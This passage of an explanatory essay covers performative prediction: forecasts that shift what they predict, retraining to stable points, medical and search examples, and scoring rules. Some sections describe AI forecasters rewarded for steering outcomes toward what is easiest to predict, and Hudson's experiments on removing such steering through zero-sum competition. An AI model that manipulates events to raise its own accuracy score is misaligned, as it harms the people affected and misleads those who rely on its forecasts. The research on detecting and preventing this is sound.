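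Their example of a biased coin shows the difference, and it works equally well for loans. Suppose half of the applicants have strong credit records and half have weak ones. The model predicts that strong applicants will repay with probability 0.5 + θ and weak applicants with probability 0.5 − θ. The lender offers lower interest rates to applicants with higher predicted probabilities, which makes their loans easier to repay. The true probabilities are then 0.7 + 0.2θ for strong applicants and 0.3 − 0.2θ for weak ones.

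Before the model existed, 70% of strong applicants repaid, so training on those records gives θ = 0.2. Once the lender uses the model, 74% of them repay. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, then 0.2496. The sequence approaches 0.25, where the model correctly predicts that 75% of strong applicants will repay.

The optimal value is higher, at one third. At that value, the model gives strong applicants an 83% chance of repaying, though only 77% do, and it understates the chances of weak applicants. But its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because more extreme predictions push the two groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes repayment in each group easier to predict.

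Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this process repeated risk minimisation, where each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced. They prove that it converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

The symbols describe how a change passes around the loop. Suppose that the parameters change by some amount.

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data move in response. If the parameters change by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε, measured by the average distance one would have to move the data to turn the old distribution into the new one.
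- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by one unit.
- γ, the strong convexity, measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the less the lowest point shifts when the slope changes.

One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is less than 1, retraining leads to the same stable model from every starting point, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least this factor each round. The ratio plays the same role as the slope of f in the newspaper example.

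If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example, the loss is a straight line with no curvature, and retraining flips the model between the two ends of its range forever, however weakly the model affects the data. When the conditions hold and the loss changes with the data at a rate of at most L, the stable and optimal models are also close together, at most 2Lε/γ apart.

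Engineers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that to check whether it is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data it would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces give no reason to change it, even if a very different model would do better.

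The framework also assumes that D has no memory, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution both times. This rules out the slower adaptation that concerned Lucas. Later researchers have studied versions with memory.

### When the model's influence is strong

The convergence condition covers only weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when a model affects outcomes strongly, as when a video platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch for longest. Suppose that average watch time is

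s + bp

where p is the predicted time, s is the part that comes from the video's own quality, and b is the strength of the feedback. Let s be 2 minutes and b be 1.5. A platform that predicts 2 minutes will observe 5, and after retraining on this it will observe 9.5, then 16.25. The predictions grow without limit.

Hardt shows that a common training technique, regularisation, can stop this. Engineers add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss, which pulls predictions towards zero. Retraining then gives

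new prediction = (s + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever the size of b is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 1, the prediction in the example settles at 4 minutes.

However, people then watch the video for 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8 minutes, twice as long as predicted. The platform does recover the relative quality of its videos. A video with s = 3 settles at a prediction of 6 minutes, so the two predictions have the same 3 to 2 ratio as the videos' quality. This may be enough for ranking videos, but a forecaster of bank runs needs the number itself to be right. The ratio also depends on b being the same for every video. If promotion helps some videos more than others, Hardt finds that retraining can still converge, but the predictions are no longer proportional to quality.

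### Rational expectations as a fixed point

Under John Muth's hypothesis of rational expectations, which Lucas later used, people's expectations are a fixed point. In a 1961 passage reproduced in *Rational Expectations* (2011), Muth concluded that a public prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense will have "no substantial effect" on the economy unless it rests on inside information.

A wheat market shows why. Suppose that farmers plant more when they expect a higher price, and the extra wheat lowers the price they actually get:

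actual price = 9 − 0.5 × expected price

If farmers expect a price of 8, they get 5. Only an expectation of 6 comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster would find this price and announce it, but Muth's farmers have already worked it out, so announcing it changes nothing. If the forecaster announced 8 instead, the farmers would ignore it and still get 6. The market is therefore passive towards the forecast, even though it reacts strongly to what farmers believe.

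In the framework of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, only the predictor learns. People always respond to a given model in the same way, and engineers may find the fixed point by trial and error. Muth's hypothesis describes people who are already at a fixed point, without explaining how they got there. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the older economists also studied one central forecast for the whole economy and assumed that a perfect private forecast was available. A machine-learning model, however, may be too simple to predict perfectly even if nobody reacts to it.

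Neither approach solves the problem of the three bank forecasts. If each depositor runs because they expect others to, a calm month and a panic can both be consistent with rational expectations.

### Accurate on average and uninformative

All the convergence results above require people to respond smoothly, which the school's 70% threshold rules out. Perdomo (2025) removes this requirement by asking for calibration, which is a little weaker than a fixed point. When a calibrated forecaster says 30%, for example, the event happens 30% of the time. Perdomo also requires calibration within many groups, such as students of each age.

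He proves that a forecaster can achieve this to within a small error however people react, as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range. The proof relies on existing methods for forecasting against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A method that works against such an opponent also works against ordinary readers.

One of these methods keeps a running total of its past errors, giving more weight to errors made when its forecast was close to the number it is now considering. A positive total means that similar forecasts have been too low, and a negative total means that they have been too high. The method announces a number at which the total is zero. If there is no such number, it announces 1 if the total is positive throughout the range and 0 if it is negative throughout. The total can't change sign without passing through zero, for the same reason that the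 curve of f had to cross the diagonal. But the continuous curve here is the forecaster's own running total, so the method works even if the public's reaction has jumps.

Perdomo turns this method into a single predictor by choosing at random among the forecasting rules it used along the way. The method needs little computing time, but it has to learn from forecasts that people have actually seen. His bound guarantees an error below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence only after about 25,000 rounds, even for the simplest check, which is that forecasts match outcomes on average. A video platform could run that many rounds in minutes, but a newspaper that publishes one forecast a month would need about two thousand years.

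Calibrated forecasts may also be useless. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is always close to whatever the forecaster announces:

f(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is more than 0.5

Suppose people join an app only if they expect others to, and f jumps over the diagonal at 0.5, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and a very slightly higher number will still be right on average. The true chance is 51% when they announce 50%, and about 49% when they announce the higher number. Anyone who treats the two forecasts as the same will find the forecaster perfectly calibrated.

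The average squared error is then about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Announcing 0% would have made the true chance 1% and the average squared error 0.01. Announcing 100% would have done equally well. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such settings has to steer events as well as match them.

The example doesn't show which outcome the forecaster should steer toward. The app's success and failure are equally easy to predict, and which is better depends on whether the app is any good. Requiring accuracy doesn't help either, because every forecast in this example, from 0% to 100%, is within one percentage point of the truth once it is announced.

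## Measuring how strongly a forecast moves its target

If the reaction function f is known, it is easy to find a forecast that will be correct once announced. Real forecasters have to estimate f from data, and so would engineers building some of the proposed safe oracles. Even large and accurate records may be useless for estimating f, because a deployed model normally gives the same forecast for every case that looks the same.

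Suppose a lender's model predicts each applicant's risk of default from x, the number of payments they have missed. Its forecast, in per cent, is p = 8x, and the lender charges more interest when the forecast is higher. Missed payments are a sign of trouble in themselves, and high interest makes a loan harder to repay, so the true risk is

risk = 4x + 0.5p

Applicants with three missed payments get a forecast of 24%, and 12 + 12 = 24% of them default. The model's forecast also matches the default rate in every other group.

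The lender now wants to know how many of these applicants would default if it gave them a forecast of 10%, with the lower interest rate that goes with it. The correct answer is 12 + 5 = 17%. But the records fit the equation risk = 8x just as well, and under that equation forecasts have no effect and 24% would still default. The records also fit risk = p, under which only 10% would default. Because p is always 8x in the records, data on more applicants would not show which equation is right.

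### Treating the forecast as a cause

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, asked when records can settle this question. They wanted to estimate

M(x, p) = the average outcome for a case with features x, given do(forecast = p)

For a single bank, whose features are fixed, this is the reaction function f(p). They prove that if the features completely determine the forecast, and the forecast affects the outcome, the records cannot identify M without further assumptions.

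They also ran simulations on real census data, to which they added an effect of forecasts on outcomes. When the features determined the forecasts, a standard learning method that received the forecast as an extra input attributed the whole outcome to it, as in the equation risk = p. When a new model then made the forecasts, this method predicted outcomes less accurately than one that ignored forecasts.

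In the lender's case, if a new model's forecasts differ from the old ones by 10 points, default rates will shift by 5 points, and an analyst who has only features and outcomes will miss the shift. Engineers therefore need to record the forecasts. They also need a way to separate the forecasts' effect on outcomes from the features' effect, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that any one of three conditions makes this possible.

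One is random variation. Suppose the lender randomly adds 3 points to each forecast or subtracts 3 points from it. Applicants with three missed payments then get a forecast of either 21% or 27%, and 22.5% or 25.5% of them default. Raising the forecast by 6 points raises the default rate by 3 points, which gives the correct effect of 0.5. But the lender would need about 3,200 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and four times as many if the gap between the forecasts were half as wide. The experiment also tests only forecasts of 21% and 27% for these applicants, so it shows what would happen at 10% only if the effect is linear.

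Some organisations already add noise to their forecasts to protect privacy. Lenders can't easily do this, since regulations limit how they may set interest rates. Forecasts can also vary by chance because the features they use are noisy. Two equally able students may get different test scores, and so different forecasts, but an analyst can use this variation only if they know how noisy the test is.

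The next condition relies on the deployed model being more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose the lender's forecast is p = 6x + x² and the resulting default rate is 7x + 0.5x². If the analyst knows that the direct effect of missed payments on default is linear, any curve in the default rates must come from the forecasts. The forecasts contain x² and the default rates contain half of it, so the effect is again 0.5. Large machine-learning models may often be complicated enough for this method. However, the analyst can't confirm from the records that the direct effect is linear. If a third missed payment directly adds more to the risk of default than a second does, the analyst will wrongly attribute the difference to the forecasts.

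The last condition is that forecasts come in a few separate categories, such as an "at risk" label for students below the school's 70% threshold for extra help. Students just below and just above the threshold are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates there measures the effect of the label. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It measures the effect only for students near the threshold, unless the analyst assumes that the label adds the same amount to everyone's chances.

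All three results assume that a forecast about one person affects only that person. This assumption doesn't hold for bank runs. A researcher who secretly showed a few depositors a higher forecast would learn how those people react, but not whether publishing it would cause a run, because that depends on how many others see it. To estimate f for a published forecast, researchers have to vary the forecast that everyone sees. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise engineers to change deployed models gradually in any case, because their conclusions depend more on assumptions the further the new forecasts are from the old ones.

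### Effects measured in search results

A search engine's ranking is partly a forecast of which result a person will want, and researchers can vary it thousands of times. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt did this without the search companies' help in *An engine not a camera* (2024). They wrote a browser extension that randomly chose an arrangement of the results for each new search and applied it before the user saw the page, usually in about 40 milliseconds. Anyone who repeated a search got the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

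Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people used the extension. The researchers dropped some unreliable records and each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. This left 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

| Change to the Google page | Effect on the result that moved down |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and second results | Share of clicks falls from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44% of its clicks |
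| Swap the first and third results | Share falls by 27 percentage points, a loss of more than half its clicks |
| Swap the second and third results | Loses 39% of its clicks |
| Move the first result down one place and add adverts and shopping boxes | Loses 66% of its clicks |

The last row covers only searches for which Google would normally show a shopping box, which were 3.2% of the total.

The first result received the most clicks in every arrangement, so clicks would have seemed to confirm any ranking a search engine used. But Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed first, so Google's ranking did contain information about what people wanted.

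Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a platform's ability to steer people its performative power. They measure it as the largest average change in behaviour that the platform could cause with a given set of actions. The extension tried only a few small changes, so its results are lower bounds on how much Google could change behaviour. This power matters legally because in 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2024.

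These figures describe people who trusted the first position as much as usual. If Google put a worse result first every day, users might learn to look further down the page or switch to another search engine, just as drivers would learn to ignore a sign that always showed 90%. The exact percentages may also not apply to everyone, because the researchers recruited the participants personally or by email.

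The effect of position also depends on what the page displays. *Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier observational study of search adverts, in which moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per view, an increase of 21%. In the browser experiment, the same move raised an ordinary result's click rate from 24% to 43%, an increase of about 79%.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a newer experiment, which tested text written by AI. It followed 1,065 people in the United States for up to two weeks. One group used Google as normal, and the other used it with a browser extension that removed the AI summaries Google often places above its results. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who could not, a reduction of 38%. When Google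 produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the summaries caused the difference. Both groups made about the same number of searches and were equally satisfied with them.

Summaries differ from forecasts, and neither experiment measured how a published probability changes the event it describes. There is little evidence that AI forecasts or scenarios have moved markets, votes or policies, and better evidence would be hard to collect. If a company publishes its AI system's gloomy forecast for chip makers and their shares fall the next day, traders may have acted on the forecast, or the same bad news may explain both the forecast and the fall. There is no comparison group because everyone could read the forecast at once, and one publication provides only one observation.

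### Accurate prognoses and untreated patients

Doctors often base treatment partly on a forecast about the patient. *When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts a forecast that a patient will return to hospital, which may lead to follow-up care that prevents the return, with a forecast of death, which may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model harming patients in this second way can appear to improve after deployment.

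The main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. Because of the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but they are also the ones who benefit from radiotherapy.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the first group, 70 survive with or without treatment. In the second, 50 survive with treatment and 30 without. A model trained on old records, from when every patient was treated, correctly predicts survival rates of 70% and 50%. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival rate is above 60%, so the patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated and 20 more of them die.

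The hospital checks the model with a common measure called AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The extra deaths widen the gap between the two groups, which raises the model's AUC.

| | Forecast for fast-growing tumours | Survival with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
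|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After deployment | 50% | 30% | 0.70 |
| After retraining | 30% | 30% | 0.70 |

A calibration check would show that the model predicted 50% survival when only 30% of patients survived. But the hospital might conclude that the model had overestimated survival and retrain it on the new data. The model would then predict 30%, the hospital would continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 30% would survive. The retrained model is calibrated and performatively stable, but none of the new records show that radiotherapy would have helped.

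AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks. Doctors use a model to identify and treat the high-risk patients, and heart attacks in that group fall to 20. The AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that judged models by AUC would withdraw this model, even though using it prevented 20 heart attacks, and keep the earlier model, whose use led to 20 deaths.

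Accuracy after deployment shows how well forecasts matched outcomes under the decisions doctors made with them, but not what would have happened under other decisions. In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that was calibrated on the old data and remains calibrated after deployment can't have helped anyone, because either doctors treated the same patients as before or they changed treatment only for patients on whom it has no effect. The retrained radiotherapy model is calibrated both times only because its "old" data come from after the harm began.

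If there are only two groups of patients and the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, a change in AUC can show whether a model did harm. In the radiotherapy example, only patients with fast-growing tumours lost treatment, so a wider gap between the two groups must mean that these patients are doing worse. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this check only for reviewing models that hospitals have already deployed without proper tests. Their results come from proofs and simulations, and don't show how often such models harm patients in real hospitals.

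Even a forecast that changes no outcome can prevent doctors from learning whether treatment would have worked. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change what happens from those that change only how it happens. If a patient would have died despite treatment, withdrawing it does not change the outcome, but the record looks the same as that of a patient whom treatment would have saved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule under which patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10% do not receive ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If ECMO improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would not find out while it followed the rule.

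*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. But those doctors, like the expert who knew which box held the prize, may have acted on information the model doesn't have, such as hopeful signs that the records don't mention.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues think the best test is a trial in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They note that guidance from American and European medical regulators concentrates instead on monitoring predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, the trial would find that 60% of patients survive without the model and 50% with it, however high its AUC. Such a trial measures the effect of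 introducing a model, but not f, which describes how survival depends on each possible forecast. To learn f, researchers would still have to vary the forecasts for similar patients, which would mean giving some doctors numbers the researchers believed were wrong.

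## How scoring for accuracy can reward moving the outcome

A forecaster who has learned how depositors react can look for a number that will be correct once the newspaper prints it, or for the number that will earn her the highest score. Under a proper scoring rule, these are the same number if the system is passive, but they usually differ if it reacts to the forecast.

### Why the best score lies away from the fixed point

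Every proper scoring rule for a yes/no event comes from a convex function G, a curve that bends upwards. If the forecaster reports p and the true probability is q, her expected score is

G(p) + G′(p)(q − p)

where G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. This expression gives the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the curve at p. Such a line never rises above the curve, so her expected score can't exceed G(q), and she gets G(q) by reporting q.

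If the system is reactive, q becomes f(p) and the expected score is

G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p)

The slope of this new expression, which shows what she gains by raising her report a little, is

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)f′(p)

At a fixed point, f(p) = p, so only the term G′(p)f′(p) remains. This term is zero only if G is flat at p or if small changes in the forecast have no effect on the public. Otherwise, the forecaster gains by moving away from the fixed point.

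Whether a forecaster gains by exaggerating upwards or downwards depends on G. Under the usual scoring rules, G is lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%, because an honest forecaster scores better on events that are nearly certain. If higher forecasts make the event more likely, a forecaster gains by raising her forecast from a fixed point above 50% or lowering it from one below 50%.

The squared error shows what she is trading. As Boeken and colleagues note, its average splits into two parts:

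average squared error = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

The term (p − f(p))² measures how wrong the forecast is, and f(p)(1 − f(p)) measures how unpredictable the outcome is. The forecaster scores better with a slightly wrong forecast if that forecast makes the outcome predictable enough.

Scoring for accuracy doesn't always make the forecast itself more extreme. Suppose a road sign shows p as the chance of a traffic jam, and drivers' reactions make the actual chance 0.8 − 0.8p. The forecast and the actual chance match at 44.4%, but the sign gets the lowest average squared error by showing 46.2%. This moves the forecast closer to even odds, but lowers the chance of a jam to 43.1%, which is further from even odds.

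Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that in the worst case this incentive could threaten human survival, since a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one. To act on this incentive, a forecaster would need far more influence than a road sign has, and would have to search for ways to use that influence.

### The bank run, scored

For the bank with correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, Oesterheld and colleagues' quadratic rule gives a score of 1 minus twice the squared error. At 90%, G′ is 1.6 and f′ is 0.64, so the slope is about 1.02, and raising the forecast by one percentage point adds about 0.01 to the expected score. The score keeps rising all the way to 100%:

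f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946

expected score = 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892

| Printed forecast | True chance of a run | Expected quadratic score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.878 | −0.252 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | Minus infinity |

A forecaster who wanted the highest quadratic score would therefore announce that a run was certain, even at a bank that would probably have avoided one if she had published a forecast of 10%. Reassuring depositors would give her a lower score, because even with the best low forecast, about 3%, about 8% of such banks have a run.

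The log score, the negative of log loss, rules out announcing 100% because the penalty would be infinite if no run occurred. The best-scoring report is about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely. The forecast is more accurate than under the quadratic score, but the bank is hardly any safer.

These rules are in current use. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes training language-model forecasters with several strictly proper rules as rewards. These rules all have the same ideal report when forecasts can't affect outcomes, but at this bank the ideal report is 97% under one rule and 100% under another.

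A forecaster who published only fixed points would still prefer some to others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point between others, like the 60% here, never has the highest score, because G is convex.

### How wrong the best reports are

Oesterheld and colleagues studied how common this problem is. They prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best-scoring report. For such a point to score best, G′(p)f′(p) would have to be exactly zero there, which has probability 0 for a random f. The earlier road sign, with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, is an exception because its fixed point is exactly 50%, where G is flat.

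The theorem doesn't say how large the error is. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the answer for any best report strictly between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p)

Under the quadratic rule, G′/G″ is p − 0.5. The error is then the strength of the reaction multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%, so it can't exceed half the steepest slope of f. Under the log rule, the limit is about 0.22 times the steepest slope.

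Suppose f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2p, so the correct forecast is 87.5%. The quadratic rule leads the forecaster to announce 100%, and the event then happens 90% of the time. This 10-point error is the largest possible for a slope of 0.2. Under the log rule, she announces about 92%, and the true chance is about 88%.

An error of a few tenths of a percentage point can matter a lot if the event is rare. Suppose f(p) = 0.008 + 0.2p, where the correct forecast is 1%. Under the log rule she announces about 0.4%, less than half the true chance of nearly 0.9%. Under the quadratic rule she announces that the event is impossible.

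Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear reactions, found the best report for each under the quadratic rule, and dropped 52 whose calculations took more than two minutes. The error, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors for the five outcomes, averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. An error of 0.10 could mean overstating one outcome's probability by 7 points and understating another's by 7. They conclude that errors above 5–10% are common in this setting.

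How common these errors are elsewhere depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. The random reactions were strong, with an average slope of more than one half by the measure Oesterheld and colleagues used. Few published forecasts are likely to have that much influence. The errors also tended to be larger when the correct forecast was far from giving every outcome an equal chance.

### A rule designed for reactive systems

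The error depends on G′/G″, so it can be reduced by choosing a G that keeps this ratio small. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere. With K = 20 and a slope of at most 1, the best report is always within 5 points of the truth, and a larger K makes the error smaller. Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential rules to prove that, with two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, a rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

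However, these rules make accuracy matter far more for some forecasts than for others. A small misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score in proportion to G″. With K = 20, G″ is 28 times larger at two thirds than at one half. Guaranteeing an error below 1 point takes K = 100, which raises that ratio to about 17 million. Nobody could pay a human forecaster amounts that vary this much, and a model trained with this rule might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similarly tight guarantee has this defect.

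The forecaster also still cares which outcome occurs. Because G increases as p goes from 0 to 1, the rule with K = 20 leads her to print about 95% at the bank, which makes a run 93% likely. The mirror-image rule, G(p) = e^(−Kp), leads her to print about 8%, which makes the true chance about 9%. Both reports are nearly honest, but the choice of rule determines whether the bank will probably have a run.

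With three outcomes, such as a bank run, a slow withdrawal of savings and calm, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. G is a surface above a triangle of possible forecasts, and honest reports along any one of its contour lines would all score the same. A forecaster who shifts her report slightly along a contour loses little. If the public's reaction to that shift makes the outcome more predictable, she can gain more than she loses.

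Oesterheld and colleagues show that for every proper scoring rule for three outcomes, some reaction function causes an error at least proportional to the strength of the reaction. But when reactions are weak, the minimum error they prove is only about 1.3% of the reaction function's slope, so a rule for many outcomes could still be good enough in practice.

### Charging only for the mistake

Boeken and colleagues propose removing the outcome's unpredictability from the score. This is possible if the same forecast applies to several similar cases. Suppose n similar banks all receive the forecast p, and a fraction r of them have runs. The forecaster's penalty is then

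(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The subtracted term corrects for chance variation in r, so the average penalty is exactly (f(p) − p)². At the bank with three fixed points, the average penalty is now 0.0029 for printing 100% and zero for printing 10%, 60% or 90%. The forecaster no longer gains by causing a run, but she also has no reason to prevent one. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each forecast, so it can't score a forecast of a single election.

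Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar result through regret. They define regret as how much better the forecaster would have scored, on the outcomes that followed, if she had reported the probabilities her forecasts caused. If she printed 100% and 94.6% of the banks had runs, she would regret not having printed 94.6%. They prove that, under some technical conditions, her average regret shrinks to zero over time if and only if her average error does.

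This result depends on how regret is defined. Other researchers compare her score with the score a different forecast would have received on the outcomes it would have caused. A forecaster who eliminates that kind of regret ends up giving the forecast that maximises her score, which for this bank is a forecast of 100%.

### Auditing the forecaster

A newspaper could also audit its forecaster, as investigators do when they demand the documents behind a misreported economic figure. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models audits that, on average, penalize the forecaster more the further her report is from the event's probability before she made the report.

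The earlier example f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p fits this model. The chance of a run starts at 20% and moves halfway towards whatever she reports. Without audits, she reports 0%. If audits penalize her by an average of c times the squared gap between her report and 20%, her best report is 0.2 − 0.15/c, or zero if that is negative. This gives 5% when c is 1, 15% when c is 3, and 19% when c is 15.

She never quite reaches 20%, because the gain from a very small lie is proportional to the lie's size, while the expected penalty is proportional to its square and therefore much smaller. In the two kinds of reaction Chan studies, the gain from a small enough lie exceeds the expected penalty under every strictly proper rule, however large the penalty is made, unless the initial chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

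The result depends on auditors rarely catching small lies, which are usually the hardest to detect. If the expected penalty in this example grew in proportion to the gap instead of its square, a large enough penalty would make 20% the best report.

Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed fee and relying on the audits alone to keep her honest. This works in the model, but the auditors have to judge how far her report is from the true chance, which the newspaper hired her to find out. A fixed fee also gives her no reason to investigate the banks more carefully. Chan adds that it is unclear how to impose the cost of an audit on an algorithm.

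A forecast that is honest in Chan's sense can also be false. In his other kind of reaction, confident forecasts make an election closer because the favourite's supporters stay at home. If a candidate's chance is 80% before the forecast, the audits reward announcing 80%, but the announcement lowers the chance to 69%.

### Markets of small traders

A forecaster with little influence over the outcome gains little by using it. Oesterheld and colleagues model a prediction market in which each trader submits a forecast and the public sees the capital-weighted average. A proper scoring rule scores each trader's own forecast. Under the quadratic rule, a trader's error is at most her share of the capital times half the steepest slope of f. If that slope is 1 and she holds 1% of the capital, her forecast is within half a percentage point of the truth. When every trader holds a small share of the capital,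 the market's forecast is close to a fixed point.

A large trader still gains by exaggerating, and her exaggeration moves the published average away from the truth. The small traders correctly forecast the outcome that this average causes, so their individual forecasts are more accurate than the published average. Traders who coordinated would have much the same effect.

The model also assumes that everyone knows f, that each person forecasts only once, and that traders care only about their scores. A trader who had bet against the bank's shares could profit from a run even if her forecast scored badly.

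### Competition between two forecasters

A decision maker can ask for a forecast of what would happen after each action she might take, instead of a single forecast of what will happen. If the forecasts affect the outcome only through her choice of action, using them won't make them false. Boeken and colleagues apply this to their Covid-19 example, in which no single forecast could be right. A forecast of few cases with social distancing and many without it stays correct whichever policy the government chooses.

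But she takes only one action, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. Suppose a regulator wants to save a failing bank. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and Plan B has a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, she chooses A and his average squared error is 0.25. If he says 20% for A and 25% for B, she chooses B and his average error falls to 0.19. His lie about A halves the bank's chance of survival, but nobody can check it because she never tries A.

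The numbers come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, who proved that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. The decision maker could sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast might be tested, but then she would sometimes have to use plans she believes are terrible. She could also reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for her, but she would have to state precisely what she wants.

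Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the other's. Steering the regulator towards an outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains from it. In the simplest version, the regulator believes the more hopeful forecast for each plan and chooses the plan that then looks best.

Suppose both forecasters say 20% for A and 25% for B. The regulator chooses B and both receive zero. If one of them tells the truth about A, the regulator switches to A. His average squared error is 0.25 and his rival's is 0.34, so he gains by being honest.

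Suppose instead that both forecasters exaggerate Plan B's chance to 90%. If one corrects his forecast to 25% and the regulator still follows the other's 90% and chooses B, the honest forecaster's average error is 0.19 and his rival's is 0.61. Hudson generalises these two cases by proving that one of the forecasters can do better by telling the truth if a lie would change the choice of plan or concerns the plan chosen. In every equilibrium, the regulator therefore chooses the best plan and receives honest forecasts about it.

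Forecasts for the rejected plans may still be somewhat wrong, because they aren't scored. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, and likewise all actions and all forecasters, only these zero-sum rules give the guarantee, so ordinary scoring won't provide it.

The guarantee assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If only one of them knows that Plan A is good, the other can't gain by correcting a lie about it. The guarantee also requires the regulator to act on the more hopeful forecast when the two disagree, which she may be unwilling to do. With exactly two forecasters, she can usually average their forecasts instead.

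Her list of actions must also be detailed enough. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks which restaurant he will enjoy without specifying the meal. The forecaster could still influence what he orders. For instance, if it predicts that he won't enjoy his lunch, he might choose something cheap. In the bank example, the forecasts would have to stay private. If depositors read that Plan A has a 50% chance, they may withdraw their money and change that chance.

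Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a randomly generated neural network to set the outcome probabilities. He trained models to predict the outcomes and deliberately rewarded them for influencing the choice of action. Without competition, the models became very accurate about the actions chosen, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum competition, accuracy and results both kept improving.

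In another experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed more of the steering, and faster, than training that merely stopped rewarding influence. These results support the theory in a setting built to match it, but they don't show what happens when forecasters know very different things about a real bank.

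### Honest forecasts that do harm

An accurate forecast can still do harm, as the retrained radiotherapy model's forecasts did. Some of these repairs would likewise leave a forecaster honestly reporting 90% for a bank where a forecast of 10% would also have been accurate.

One could ask the forecaster to choose the better fixed point. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an oracle so trusted that share prices would rise if it forecast a rise and fall if it forecast a fall. Having it pick the forecast that is better for humanity would require specifying what is better, which is the problem people hoped to avoid by using an oracle.

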